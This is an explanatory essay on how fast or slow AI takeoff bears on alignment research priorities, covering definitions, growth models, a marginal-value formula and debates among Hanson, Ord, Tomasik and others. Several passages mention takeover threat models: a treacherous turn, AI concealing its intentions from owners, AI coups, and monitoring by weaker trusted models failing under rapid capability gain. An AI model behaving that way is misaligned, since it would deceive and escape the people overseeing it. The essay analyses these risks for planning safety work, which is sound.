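# How research priorities depend on whether AI takeoff is fast or slow

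## What takeoff speed means

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in almost every field. Some writers expect it to last days or months. Others expect years or decades, and many sceptics doubt that it will happen at all. The length matters to anyone choosing what to research now, especially in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. If takeoff lasts a week, only alignment research finished before it begins can help. If it lasts twenty years, researchers can study nearly human-level systems directly, and legislatures have time to pass laws about them.

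### Speed, continuity, concentration and timelines

People often mean quite different things by "fast takeoff" or "slow takeoff". Matthew Barnett complained about this in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), which catalogues about a dozen usages. Much of the confusion comes from treating four variables as one.

Takeoff speed refers to how much calendar time takeoff takes. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. Older texts call these "hard" and "soft" takeoffs, though "hard" usually also meant that a single system would outgrow everyone else's ability to control it.

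In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), Barnett calls a takeoff continuous if the development of powerful AI roughly follows an extrapolation of past progress. Continuous progress can still be fast. In 2014, generative adversarial networks, a kind of neural network that learns to produce images, made poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018 they made nearly photorealistic ones, and no paper in between was far ahead of the one before it. The opposite of continuity is a jump, which the researcher Katja Grace measures in years of earlier progress: if a score that used to rise 10 points a year rises 200 points in one step, the jump equals twenty years of progress. A weakness of the definition is that the result depends on which period one extrapolates from. For example, someone projecting from the eighteenth century would have missed the industrial revolution.

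Concentration is about who has the powerful AI. In a unipolar outcome one project holds decisive power, and in a multipolar outcome many projects hold some. The economist Robin Hanson's view is the standard example of how this differs from speed. He argued for years against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of one system overtaking the world, yet, as *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out, he thought machine intelligence could make the economy double within months, with the growth spread across many projects. Gradual progress can also concentrate power. Rifles improved over decades, and the nations rich enough to manufacture them still gained a large advantage over those that were not. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing in 2014 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expect a slow takeoff to make a multipolar outcome likelier, because developers have time to license out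 copies and competitors have time to catch up. They offer this as a tendency, and the rifle case is a reason not to treat it as a rule.

Timelines, meaning how long it will be until human-level AI arrives, are separate from takeoff speed. AI could reach human level in 2060 and far surpass it within a week, or reach it in 2028 and take fifteen years to far surpass it. Timelines also change priorities. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of supporting candidates for state office, which is worth more if the critical period comes in 2035 or 2045, because the candidates can rise to more influential posts by then. Detailed plans for using safety techniques that are ready today are worth most if the critical period comes soon.

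Takeoff speed and timelines are correlated, but writers disagree about the direction. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that a person who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect a longer wait before it starts. The blogger Raemon leans the other way in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. If progress is smooth, people put AI to work on AI development early, so the whole process may finish sooner than one in which AI contributes little until a late jump. The two claims are compatible because Cotra is talking about how long takeoff lasts, while Raemon is talking about whether progress is continuous. Scott Alexander compares a gradual curve with a sudden one in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. The gradual curve is higher at every point, which means its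 AI is already doing more at each date. Yudkowsky found it disingenuous to say that a slow takeoff means more impact sooner, and "sooner" is ambiguous here. AI may transform the economy well before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and still do so later than someone with short timelines expects.

### Three yardsticks for speed

Writers disagree about which period to time, even when they consider only speed. The oldest measure is the time from near-human to far-superhuman ability. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from a roughly human-level system to one vastly more intelligent than all of present humanity combined. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical precedents for AI progress, lists his bands as minutes to days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow. Cotton-Barratt and Ord set a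 lower endpoint, either AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. They count days to months as fast and years to decades as slow. Bostrom would therefore call both an eight-month and a three-year takeoff moderate, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the first fast and the second slow.

The start and end of a takeoff are both hard to identify. The starting point is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Planned Obsolescence warns that people with the very shortest timelines tend to mean something mild by it. A mild definition is met earlier, so the takeoff looks longer than it would under a strict one. Other critics would measure takeoff by the work required to align the systems instead of by time. That is closer to what an alignment researcher wants to know, but nobody has a good way to measure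 it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if no such interval precedes the one-year doubling. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. Suppose output grows by 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent in successive years and then doubles in the fifth. The first four years multiply output by about 2.24, so this takeoff is slow. If growth instead never exceeded 5 percent before the doubling year, no earlier four-year interval would come near a doubling, and the takeoff would be fast.

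Christiano's test has the advantage of using figures that statisticians already publish, so applying it doesn't require agreement on what counts as superintelligence. But the test only determines which of two economic events comes first. AI systems could go from human level to far beyond it in three months, and the takeoff would still be slow by this test if weaker systems had already doubled output over the preceding four years. Output may also be the wrong measure. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that output is a poor proxy for the dates people care about, such as when AI could develop a dangerous bioweapon, and that measured growth could even fall during full automation.

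Cotra measures takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last twenty years or so across those fields, would happen in one calendar year.

On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes unfathomably superhuman within months. Physical technology changes rather little during those months, then advances by the equivalent of centuries of human work within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI cannot speed up its own improvement that much until it has also automated the physical side of making AI. Progress accelerates more gradually, and people see signs of it in the physical world before AI can fully replace scientists. Even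 so, Planned Obsolescence describes the slow view as leading from automated science to an unrecognisable world within years. A reader who meets "slow takeoff" in a text from 2014 may picture decades of preparation, but many people who use the phrase now mean only a few years.

Takeoff speed, measured this way, also affects how concentrated power becomes. If AI produces a hundred years of technological progress per calendar year, a project with a six-month lead is fifty years ahead. At five years of progress per calendar year, the same lead puts it two and a half years ahead.

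This argument has a weakness that Epoch AI finds in others like it. They assume that a shortage of very capable workers is the main thing holding technology back, and hardly anyone has worked out how hard particular technologies are to build. A nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, whoever is doing the work. Epoch AI wants researchers to pick one technology, state their assumptions about the AI, and estimate the time or resources it would need to develop that technology. Until more researchers do this, figures for "years of progress per year" will remain mostly guesses.

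Many sceptics about AI risk expect no takeoff. Cotra suspects that they expect something they call AGI very soon, but do not expect AI to transform the physical world for a very long time. On their view, automated research might make science modestly faster, or might only keep it going at its old pace when it would otherwise have stalled. In *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen supports the expectation of modest effects by pointing out that North America has changed beyond recognition since 1600, yet annual growth has seldom strayed far from 2 percent, a rate at which output takes 35 years to double. He admits that he cannot satisfactorily explain this regularity, which makes it weaker evidence about the future. Hanson reads the longer record as a series of growth modes, each faster than the last, which would make the past 400 years a poor guide to the next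 mode. Barnett adds that superintelligent machines could exist without a takeoff in this economic sense, which means very high growth, with perhaps 30 percent in a year as the threshold.

### Recursive self-improvement in two equations

Most arguments for a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. In the classic version, the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every person at all intellectual activities would also design better machines than people can.

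Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, put the idea into two equations in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). Let I be the intelligence of AI systems at time t. While people do the engineering, their effort adds a constant amount c each year:

dI/dt = c, which gives I(t) = I₀ + ct

Here I₀ is the starting level, and I grows in a straight line. Once AI systems do the engineering, the yearly gain is proportional to how intelligent they already are:

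dI/dt = kI, which gives I(t) = I₀e^(kt)

That is exponential growth, which eventually overtakes any linear growth, but Tomasik stresses that this may take a long time. In an invented example, AI starts at I = 100 and human engineers add c = 10 points a year. If k = 0.05 a year, self-improving AI gains only about 5 points in its first year, half of what the engineers add.

| Years | Human engineers, c = 10 | Feedback, k = 0.05 | Feedback, k = 0.5 |
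|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 150 | 128 | about 1,200 |
| 14 | 240 | 201 | about 110,000 |
| 25 | 350 | 349 | about 27 million |

With k = 0.05, the feedback path takes about 14 years to grow as fast as the human path and about 25 to reach the same level. With k = 0.5, it is ahead from the start. The threshold is k = 0.1, where its first gain equals the human path's. Knowing that AI improves AI therefore tells us very little about speed, which depends on the constants. The fast and slow views in Cotra's post differ partly over these constants. Software improving software could have a high k, while a loop that also requires chip factories and power plants would probably have a lower one.

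Center on Long-Term Risk also carries Tomasik's doubts about the form of the second equation. Why should progress be proportional to intelligence? Problems may get harder as the easy gains run out. Hanson's example, which Tomasik borrows, is that computers made engineers much more productive for decades without accelerating the improvement of computer chips, because the design tasks got harder too. Tomasik adds that people today are improving systems far less intelligent than themselves, which ought to be easier than improving an equal. (He first wrote this in 2014, and it is a weaker point the closer AI comes to its engineers.)

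The equation could also underestimate growth. Both takeoff views that Cotra describes involve growth faster than exponential, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the yearly gain is proportional to the square of I and starts at 5 points, as in the table's slower feedback case, the first doubling takes 10 years, the second 5 and the third 2.5, and the formula reaches infinity in year 20. Growth that starts slowly can therefore still become fast, although physical limits must flatten the curve at some point.

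Tomasik thinks the better argument for an intelligence explosion is that digital minds run faster than brains and can be copied. Research that takes these minds many working years could look very fast to people. He doubts that this would leave only one winner, because any wealthy and technically sophisticated group not far behind the leader could speed up its own work in the same way.

### Who will hold control

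Tomasik suspects that, for practical purposes, the better question is whether a few developers or society at large will mainly control the outcome, rather than how long takeoff will last. If a few developers will control it, people who want to do good should try to influence a core group of AI experts, or the corporate and military leaders above them. If society at large will shape AI, governance and social dynamics matter much more, and people without technical training can affect how others deploy the technology and adjust it as it matures.

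A technical lead would not by itself guarantee dominance. Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, notes that the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use them to destroy the Soviet Union. He concedes that AI would allow far better surveillance, which might let a monopolist keep its position without drastic measures. He thought a soft takeoff, spread across society, was more likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord nonetheless advised aiming today's safety research at fast scenarios. Theirs is one of several competing research directions. The others are waiting until the systems are easier to study, looking for simple principles of intelligence, doing the technical work that industry will leave undone, and shaping institutions over decades.

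## The case for working as if takeoff will be fast

Cotton-Barratt and Ord base their advice on where one more hour of safety research would make the most difference, without claiming that a fast takeoff is likely. The advice therefore applies even to someone who expects a slow takeoff and would prefer one.

They argue that a slow takeoff could make researchers' work several times more valuable by letting them study nearly human-level systems directly. Early safety work suffers from what Ord calls nearsightedness, the handicap of working on a problem before anyone knows its form. A researcher may spend years on one kind of AI, only for developers to build another.

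A slow takeoff would also bring far more people into safety work. Once the danger looks imminent, public support for this work could match or exceed support for work on climate change. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the total amount of work might then be hundreds of times what had been done before. They accept that some research has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for a year may not replace one person working for a hundred years. But they expect the quantity of good work to outweigh this, and a slower takeoff leaves more time for sequential work anyway.

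Today's research should mostly address a fast takeoff because its marginal value, the good done by one more unit of work given all the work that others do, is higher in that case. Hardly anyone joins in after a fast takeoff starts, so a contribution made today is a noticeable share of all the work ever done on the problem. In a slow takeoff, the same contribution is a tiny share of a much larger and better-informed effort. Focusing on the fast case is a hedge against an outcome that researchers may think both unlikely and undesirable.

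The same reasoning applies to when risks might arrive. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that, all else being equal, it is better to work sooner and to work on risks that might come early. He relies on uncertainty about when each risk will arrive, diminishing returns to extra work, and an expectation that more people will work on these risks later. He suggests that people may be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon, although he considers those scenarios relatively unlikely. Ord had recommended in an essay that much of the research on specific risks be left to later decades, but he added a note to that essay accepting Cotton-Barratt's point as a major reason to do some of it sooner.

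### Bostrom's advice to activists

Bostrom made a parallel argument about politics in *Superintelligence*. If governments see an intelligence explosion coming, they will probably take charge and individual activists will have little influence, but activists could matter much more if elites underestimate AI until late. Bostrom suggests, in a passage Tomasik quotes for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that activists seeking the greatest expected impact may do best to plan mostly for scenarios in which governments notice late, even if they think it more likely that the big players will take control.

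If governments have a 20 percent chance of noticing late, the odds of the neglected case are one to four, so a campaigner's work would have to count for more than four times as much there. At 5 percent, it would have to count for more than nineteen times as much.

Bostrom observed at the time that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) calls Bostrom's discussion politically naive, partly because it assumes that technology firms are not already tied to national security. If Carrigan is right, governments are less likely to stay out until the last moment, and the advice to act as if they will requires a larger difference in influence to work. Tomasik warns that people who act as if governments will get involved late should not start believing that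 they will, and the same caution applies to fast takeoff.

### A formula for the threshold

The formula below shows how likely a fast takeoff must be to justify work on it today. It illustrates the argument in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2014 essay, but the essay contains no formula, and the inputs here are invented.

Suppose the benefit of safety work grows with the logarithm of the total amount done. Going from 10 units of work to 100 then does as much good as going from 100 to 1,000. If others do B units, and k measures how tractable the problem is, one more unit is worth about k/B. Let p be the chance of a fast takeoff, with the subscripts f and s marking the fast and slow cases. A unit aimed at the fast case has an expected value of p × k_f / B_f. A unit aimed at the slow case is worth (1 − p) × d × k_s / B_s, where d is the share of today's slow-case work that stays useful once better-informed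 researchers arrive. Work on the fast case wins when

p/(1 − p) > (k_s × d / k_f) × (B_f / B_s)

The left side is the odds of a fast takeoff. With d = 1, so that none of today's slow-case work becomes obsolete, three sets of inputs give these thresholds:

| Others' work in the slow case, relative to the fast case | Tractability of the fast case, relative to the slow case | Fast-case work wins if p exceeds |
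|---|---|---|
| 100 times | equal | about 1% |
| 10 times | equal | about 9% |
| 100 times | one tenth | about 9% |

The result depends on the ratio of B_s to B_f and on diminishing returns. Someone who is 98 percent confident of a slow takeoff should still work on the fast case if the ratio is a hundred, but not if it is ten. The 2014 essay's figure of "hundreds of times" is a guess about how society would respond, relative to a field that was tiny at the time. All the work researchers do before takeoff counts towards B_f, so the ratio shrinks as the field grows in advance.

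The ratio should also count useful work instead of researchers, because large teams lose time to coordination and some steps cannot start until others finish. If each tenfold increase in researchers produced only five times as much useful work, a hundred times the researchers would produce 25 times the work, and the threshold would be nearly 4 percent.

The assumption of logarithmic returns also needs justification. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum version of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay, a reader asked whether the argument depends on how close to success each scenario already is. The reply was that nobody has robust evidence about how hard the problem is, so it makes sense to spread one's guesses widely. Suppose the problem might need anything from 10 to a million units of work, with each tenfold range equally likely. Before any work is done, the chance that the unit after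 the first 100 will be the one that solves the problem is about 1 in 1,150. For the unit after the first 10,000, the chance is about 1 in 115,000. The next unit is therefore a hundredth as valuable after a hundred times as much work, as the formula assumes.

Other curves give quite different answers. If benefits grew with the square root of total work, a hundredfold ratio would make a unit only ten times as valuable in the fast case, and the 1 percent threshold would rise to 9 percent. If returns did not diminish, the threshold would be 50 percent. And if researchers had good reason to think that alignment needs at least 5,000 units of work, and expected only 100 in a fast takeoff, one more unit there would achieve almost nothing. The forum reply allowed for such a curve only for someone who understands the problem very well and has good reason to trust that understanding.

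Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, comes fairly close to that last position. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he says that alignment probably couldn't be solved in a few months, or in a decade if only humans did the research. If one unit of work achieves a hundredth as much in the fast case, the hundredfold ratio cancels out and the threshold rises to 50 percent. But work on the fast case can start years before takeoff, so its prospects also depend on how much time is left before takeoff begins.

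The threshold is lower if work done now for the slow case is likely to become obsolete. Ord thought that specific research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Setting d to one tenth lowers the threshold from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, provided that today's fast-case work does not also become obsolete. If a fast takeoff begins in 2045, fast-case work done in 2026 on the systems of 2026 may be obsolete too, and d should then measure only how much more value the slow-case work loses.

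The formula also gives success the same value at either speed. Forethought roughly estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if full automation of AI research arrives by 2035 than if it arrives by 2027. One reason is that institutions probably respond better when takeoff is slower. A difference of that size between slow and fast takeoffs would raise the 1 percent threshold to at most about 1.5 percent, so it matters much less than the uncertainty about how much work others will do.

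Even when extra work does more good in the fast case, that doesn't mean everyone should work on it, because each person who joins raises B_f. With a 5 percent chance of a fast takeoff, a hundredfold ratio and equal tractability, extra work should go to the fast case until B_f is about 5.3 times its original level. After that, the next unit of work does more good in the slow case.

In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) suspects that something similar has happened with timelines. He wants governments, civil society and academics to hedge more against AI arriving soon, but thinks the professionals already working on AI risk may have moved from hedging to betting on it. A commenter there defends the focus on short timelines partly because such work tends to remain useful if timelines turn out long, while work for long timelines is less useful if they turn out short. If half the value of fast-case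 work also carried over to a slow takeoff, and nothing carried over the other way, a 9 percent threshold would fall to just under 5 percent.

### Tomasik's objections

Tomasik calls the argument reasonable but doubts that a fast takeoff is probable enough to deserve the highest priority. He finds takeoffs of months, days or hours "pretty improbable". If that means 3 percent, the fast case should still take priority at a hundredfold ratio with equal tractability, but not in the other two rows of the table. Low probability is therefore a good objection only for someone who also expects society to respond more modestly or thinks people can do little about a fast takeoff.

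Tomasik suggests that the best target may be a takeoff lasting a few years. The formula has only two cases, but it can be extended to three. Suppose a takeoff of months has a 5 percent chance, one of a few years 45 percent and one of decades 50 percent, and that others do 1, 10 and 100 units of work on them respectively. Dividing each chance by the amount of work gives scores of 5, 4.5 and 0.5. The shortest takeoff scores slightly higher than one of a few years, but the order reverses if research on the latter is even 12 percent more tractable. On these numbers, focusing on takeoffs of a few years looks quite sensible, while focusing on takeoffs of decades does not.

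Tomasik also argues that starting early may help shape how society approaches a slow takeoff. His example of a lasting early influence is the imagery of the *Terminator* films, which still affects almost every popular discussion of AI risk. In the formula, d can therefore exceed 1, because a small early effort changes what many more people do later. Ord thought that work on growth or on finding a better direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early, and that an hour spent building a movement might well produce a hundred later hours. With a hundredfold ratio and equal tractability, d = 10 raises the threshold to 9 percent and d = 100 raises it to 50 percent.

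This objection can reverse the result by itself, but only for some kinds of work. People recruited in 2026 can also work on fast-takeoff problems if they have time to train before takeoff starts, so much of the benefit of recruitment counts in both the fast and slow cases. Influence on how legislators first think about AI is more specific to the slow case, since legislators need time to act on those ideas. The original argument is strongest for ordinary experiments on current models, which have no such multiplier.

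Tomasik's remaining objection is that predicting more accurately what will happen usually matters more than refining estimates of how valuable each outcome would be. Medieval philosophers, he says, would have achieved more by asking whether God existed than by calculating which acts of worship had the greatest upside. Thinking about the most likely future also helps with choices outside AI, such as work on governance, values or international relations, whereas studying one unlikely scenario may be of little use to anyone else.

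The formula does not resolve this objection, because it treats its inputs as known. The thresholds above run from 0.1 to 50 percent, depending on quantities that nobody has measured. Someone who gives fast takeoff a 3 percent chance could completely change their priorities after learning whether a slow takeoff would attract ten or a hundred times more work. Research into such questions is therefore valuable, which supports Tomasik, but that doesn't mean an alignment researcher should switch to slow-takeoff problems in the meantime.

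### Whether to push for a slower takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord limit their advice to direct technical work. They say people choosing a strategic direction should not assume a fast takeoff, because their decisions may affect how likely it is. The formula treats p as fixed, which is reasonable for a researcher running one more experiment but wrong for a government negotiating a treaty on AI development.

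Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 40 percent in a fast takeoff and 70 percent in a slow one. A policy that cuts the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 to 20 percent would then raise the overall chance of a good outcome by 3 percentage points. A planner who assumed a fast takeoff would put that chance at 40 percent with or without the policy, and so would see no reason to pursue it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought safety researchers had taken the advice to work on fast scenarios but had perhaps given too little weight to making slow ones more likely. They worried that publicity about the power of recursive self-improvement could encourage people to build systems capable of it. They also suggested that opaque, brain-like designs might improve themselves more slowly.

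A slower takeoff is desirable mainly because it allows more safety work. Forethought adds that the most promising defences, which use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, work less well when abilities rise quickly. In the podcast episode *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says that self-improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but that even a temporary acceleration would be dangerous. Compressing five years of progress into one could bypass the smaller accidents that usually prompt regulation and widen the leader's advantage over its competitors.

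The effect on the distribution of power is less clear. Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that a multipolar outcome would stay closer to the existing balance of power and be less exposed to a single failure, such as a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. They do not claim that multipolar outcomes are better overall. Tomasik sees a case for fast takeoff, since one dominant power could prevent disastrous conflict among AIs. But he thinks a slow takeoff gives more people a chance to take part and compromise, and generally makes it more likely that people keep control of AI, though a fast takeoff run by a very careful group might go better than a slow one run by committees.

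A long takeoff also has its own dangers. Forethought points out that the years just before superintelligence may carry unusually high risks of engineered pandemics and war between great powers. An added risk of 1 percent a year would come to nearly 10 percent over a decade. That might not outweigh the benefits of more safety work, but it has to be weighed against them.

Some people who want a slow takeoff oppose slowing AI now. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning without fully accepting it. If developers hold back while computing power keeps accumulating, they can make a sudden jump when they resume. Coordination may also be easier while only a handful of companies lead. And researchers may learn more in a month with nearly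 dangerous systems than in a month without them.

The argument depends heavily on that last comparison. One commenter on the essay guesses that a six-month pause now would lose about three months later, when systems are more capable. On that guess, the pause is worthwhile unless a later month is worth more than two present ones. Another commenter guesses that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make the pause a clear loss. Another reader objects that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company cannot choose a slow takeoff by hurrying AI development.

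Bostrom (2026) also recommends speed at first. He asks what timing would be best for particular people's lives, rather than for the existence of future generations. In many of his models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The pause would come when researchers can study the system they are worried about, but he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

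The AI Futures Project would slow AI development for much longer. Its plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, with superintelligence arriving in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan aims to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Kokotajlo, one of the planners, tells Rodriguez and Cox that if the agreement collapsed, a new race could begin with ten or even a hundred times more computing power than before. Under the plan, countries would therefore respond to a collapse by destroying data centres built since the agreement. Ord suggests restricting chipmaking equipment so that less computing power builds up.

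Kokotajlo's team gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does. The planners consider verification feasible because about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect. As part of the technical work towards such a deal, Kokotajlo wants hardware specialists to build and test verification devices now. These devices are valuable almost entirely because they would help make a slower takeoff possible.

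## The case for waiting if takeoff will be slow

If takeoff will be slow, much of today's safety research may be too early. Robin Hanson has argued this for longer than almost anyone else. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that AI will be a big part of the world when it arrives and will at some point deserve a fair amount of effort. But he objects to spending heavily before anyone knows how the systems will work or how they will fit into the economy. He argues that people will know more later and that money saved now will have grown by then, so spending it today requires a special reason.

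### The exception for a sudden takeoff

Hanson finds it plausible that a sudden, concentrated takeoff, which he and Yudkowsky call "foom", would require early safety work. In this scenario, a small team finds a big improvement to its AI, the improved AI helps find more, and within hours to months this one project is more powerful than the rest of the world put together. Nobody could predict when the takeoff would start or correct it once it had started. But Hanson thinks the scenario is possible but unlikely, because one project that starts out tiny has to outdo everyone else combined, including all the other AI projects. Very capable machines would not be enough for that, nor would an economy in which AI innovates much faster than people do now.

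He sees only one other reason for society at large to worry so much now, which is wanting to keep all future generations under the present generation's control. He thinks that would be very hard and not obviously worth doing, since every generation so far has slowly lost control of the world to the next.

Much of this disagreement is about what Hanson calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress arrives in a few large pieces instead of many small ones. Suppose human-level AI is on average two centuries away. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is about 1 in 200, which Hanson agrees would be high enough to act on. If it depends instead on a hundred discoveries in sequence, each taking two years on average, it has roughly a two in three chance of arriving within about 20 years of the two-century mark, and the chance of it arriving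 next year is practically zero.

Hanson argues that innovation mostly comes in small pieces. His evidence is that the most-cited papers in every academic field receive a fairly small share of citations, and that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. He also recalls an analysis of AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at the board game Go, which found it on trend when plotted against computing power, although it looked like a jump when plotted against time.

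The calculation also depends on how far away AI is, and Hanson's estimate looks much less plausible now than it did in 2019. He expected human-level AI to take at least a century, perhaps several, largely because experienced researchers saw slow progress in their own subfields. Even Ord, who has doubts about an intelligence explosion, said only that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, in an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026. Someone could accept Hanson's view of small steps and still conclude that most of them have already happened.

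### Learning control from working systems

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson expects that if AI resembles earlier technologies such as energy or transport, many suppliers will sell systems of similar ability, the systems will improve no faster than customers can put them to use, and people will mostly deal with problems as they appear. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to the right places, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or army could do more damage if it stopped answering to its investors or its government. Hanson compares this to a coup, a danger that human managers and officers already pose and that mainly hurts whoever loses control. He thinks liability insurance is enough for cars and planes, which can injure bystanders.

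Hanson also thinks people learn to control a system mainly by studying in detail how it works. Engineers look for nuclear plant accidents that have never happened by starting from a particular design and asking what would follow if a certain pipe burst or strut broke. They cannot do the same for a machine that nobody has designed. In the conversation with AI Impacts, he imagines asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war or social media addiction. He considers it crazy to set up a research field so long before anyone can use it.

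His argument about saving depends heavily on how long the wait is. If the real return is 5 percent a year, a dollar grows to about $1.28 in five years, $2.65 in 20 years and $130 in a century. Saving alone therefore makes a strong case for waiting if AI is a century away, but if AI is five years away, the case rests almost entirely on how much researchers will learn in the meantime.

Hanson would keep some people working on the problem, because someone always has to be asking whether the time has come. He thinks a dozen could be enough, or perhaps a hundred if the research is interesting for other reasons. To judge when to start building the field, he suggests tracking measures such as which aspects of hard problems AI can't yet handle. Raising the alarm too soon is also risky, because people who have heard false warnings for decades may ignore a true one. Enthusiasts for space colonisation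 have been saying for fifty years that the time is now, and Hanson expects the public to be just as sceptical when the time really comes.

After ChatGPT appeared, he restated his position in *AI risk, again* (2023). He expects a transition to much faster economic growth sometime in the next few centuries, and he expects it to last about a decade. He thinks that is plenty of time for the usual testing of large computer systems to reveal alignment problems, and he would rather wait to work harder on control until people can see serious problems. He also fears that regulation could stop progress altogether, as he believes it mostly did with nuclear power.

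Bostrom thought a slow takeoff less likely than a faster one, but he largely agreed with Hanson about its implications. He wrote in *Superintelligence* that better solutions would gradually emerge during a slow takeoff and make most earlier preparations obsolete. That is a good reason to expect early methods not to survive, but a weaker reason not to develop them, since people may learn how to find the replacements by working on the early methods.

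### Whether ten years is long enough

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) replies to Hanson's restatement, in which he moved his historical comparison to the year 1500. It accepts that people in 1500 could have done little to plan for controlling twentieth-century organisations. But its author expects that, within a decade or two, AI will be far more intelligent than any human team and will probably cause extinction if people control it badly. Hanson rejects those premises, so each side's argument partly fails to address the other's. When to start work depends most on when dangerous systems will arrive. If they are twenty years away, the fair comparison is with people planning twenty years ahead, which they often do with some success.

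A commenter on the reply doubts that ordinary testing is as good as Hanson assumes. Outside a few areas such as chip design, medicine and aerospace, companies routinely release buggy software, and many of the stricter testing techniques are hard to apply to machine-learning models. Another commenter answers that businesses track revenue closely and would investigate if customers started leaving. That would catch the failing taxi scheduler but not an AI preparing a treacherous turn. Hanson does mention an AI hiding its intentions from its owners, but only as part of the sudden takeoff he considers unlikely, and it is hard to see why concealment would require a sudden takeoff. A commenter on *Linkpost: Robin Hanson, Why not wait on AI risk* notes that Christiano and others who expect smooth progress still worry about AI coups.

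Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher, points out that people can watch a program misbehave and still not know how to fix it. In his view, the length of takeoff matters only relative to the time alignment takes. He thinks a hundred years would be slow enough, and ten might be if alignment has an easy, cheap solution that someone finds immediately and everyone else can see is right. Otherwise, researchers also have to persuade the relevant developers, and involving standards committees, regulators and treaty negotiators could add years or decades.

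Suppose the warning period, in which AI is visibly powerful but people can still correct its course, lasts ten years. If the research takes two years and adoption takes one, researchers could wait seven years and still finish in time. If the research takes eight years and adoption takes five, they would have to start three years before the warning period begins. Nobody knows how long either stage will take, so Hanson's decade may or may not be enough.

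### Which work to do early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord divides work by type instead of asking whether to start now or wait. His reason for delay is that we are nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that another risk was more serious, that policy work would have achieved more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. None of that would be her fault, but she would have done more good by working later.

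Course-setting, which means noticing that an effort is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it, is worth more when done early. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training people who can work on several. The longer this goes on, the more careers it misdirects. Byrnes makes a similar argument about AI itself. While a type of AI still needs decades of work and many new insights, people may be able to hold it back in favour of a safer type. Once the code for a nearly complete system is public, they can't stop others from using and improving it.

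Ord uses "self-improvement" here to mean people and organisations becoming more capable. A university degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end, because the graduate has more years to use it. Gaining political influence or making an organisation less likely to collapse is also worth more early on, if the improvement lasts without much upkeep. Growing a movement is also more useful early on, although Ord warns that a movement that recruits too quickly may lose its core values or fall apart.

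Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another. A construction company can't build the tenth floor of a skyscraper until the ninth is there to support it, however many builders it hires. Ord is less sure of serial depth than of his other reasons for starting early, because the examples he knows from business suggest lead times of only a couple of years.

Ord and Hanson would both leave most research on specific problems until later, and Ord's examples of growth include investing the money, as Hanson advises. They disagree mainly about building a field, which Hanson considers pointless far in advance and Ord considers one of the best uses of the early years. Ord would also allow some early technical research if it shows whether a risk is credible or gives the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers.

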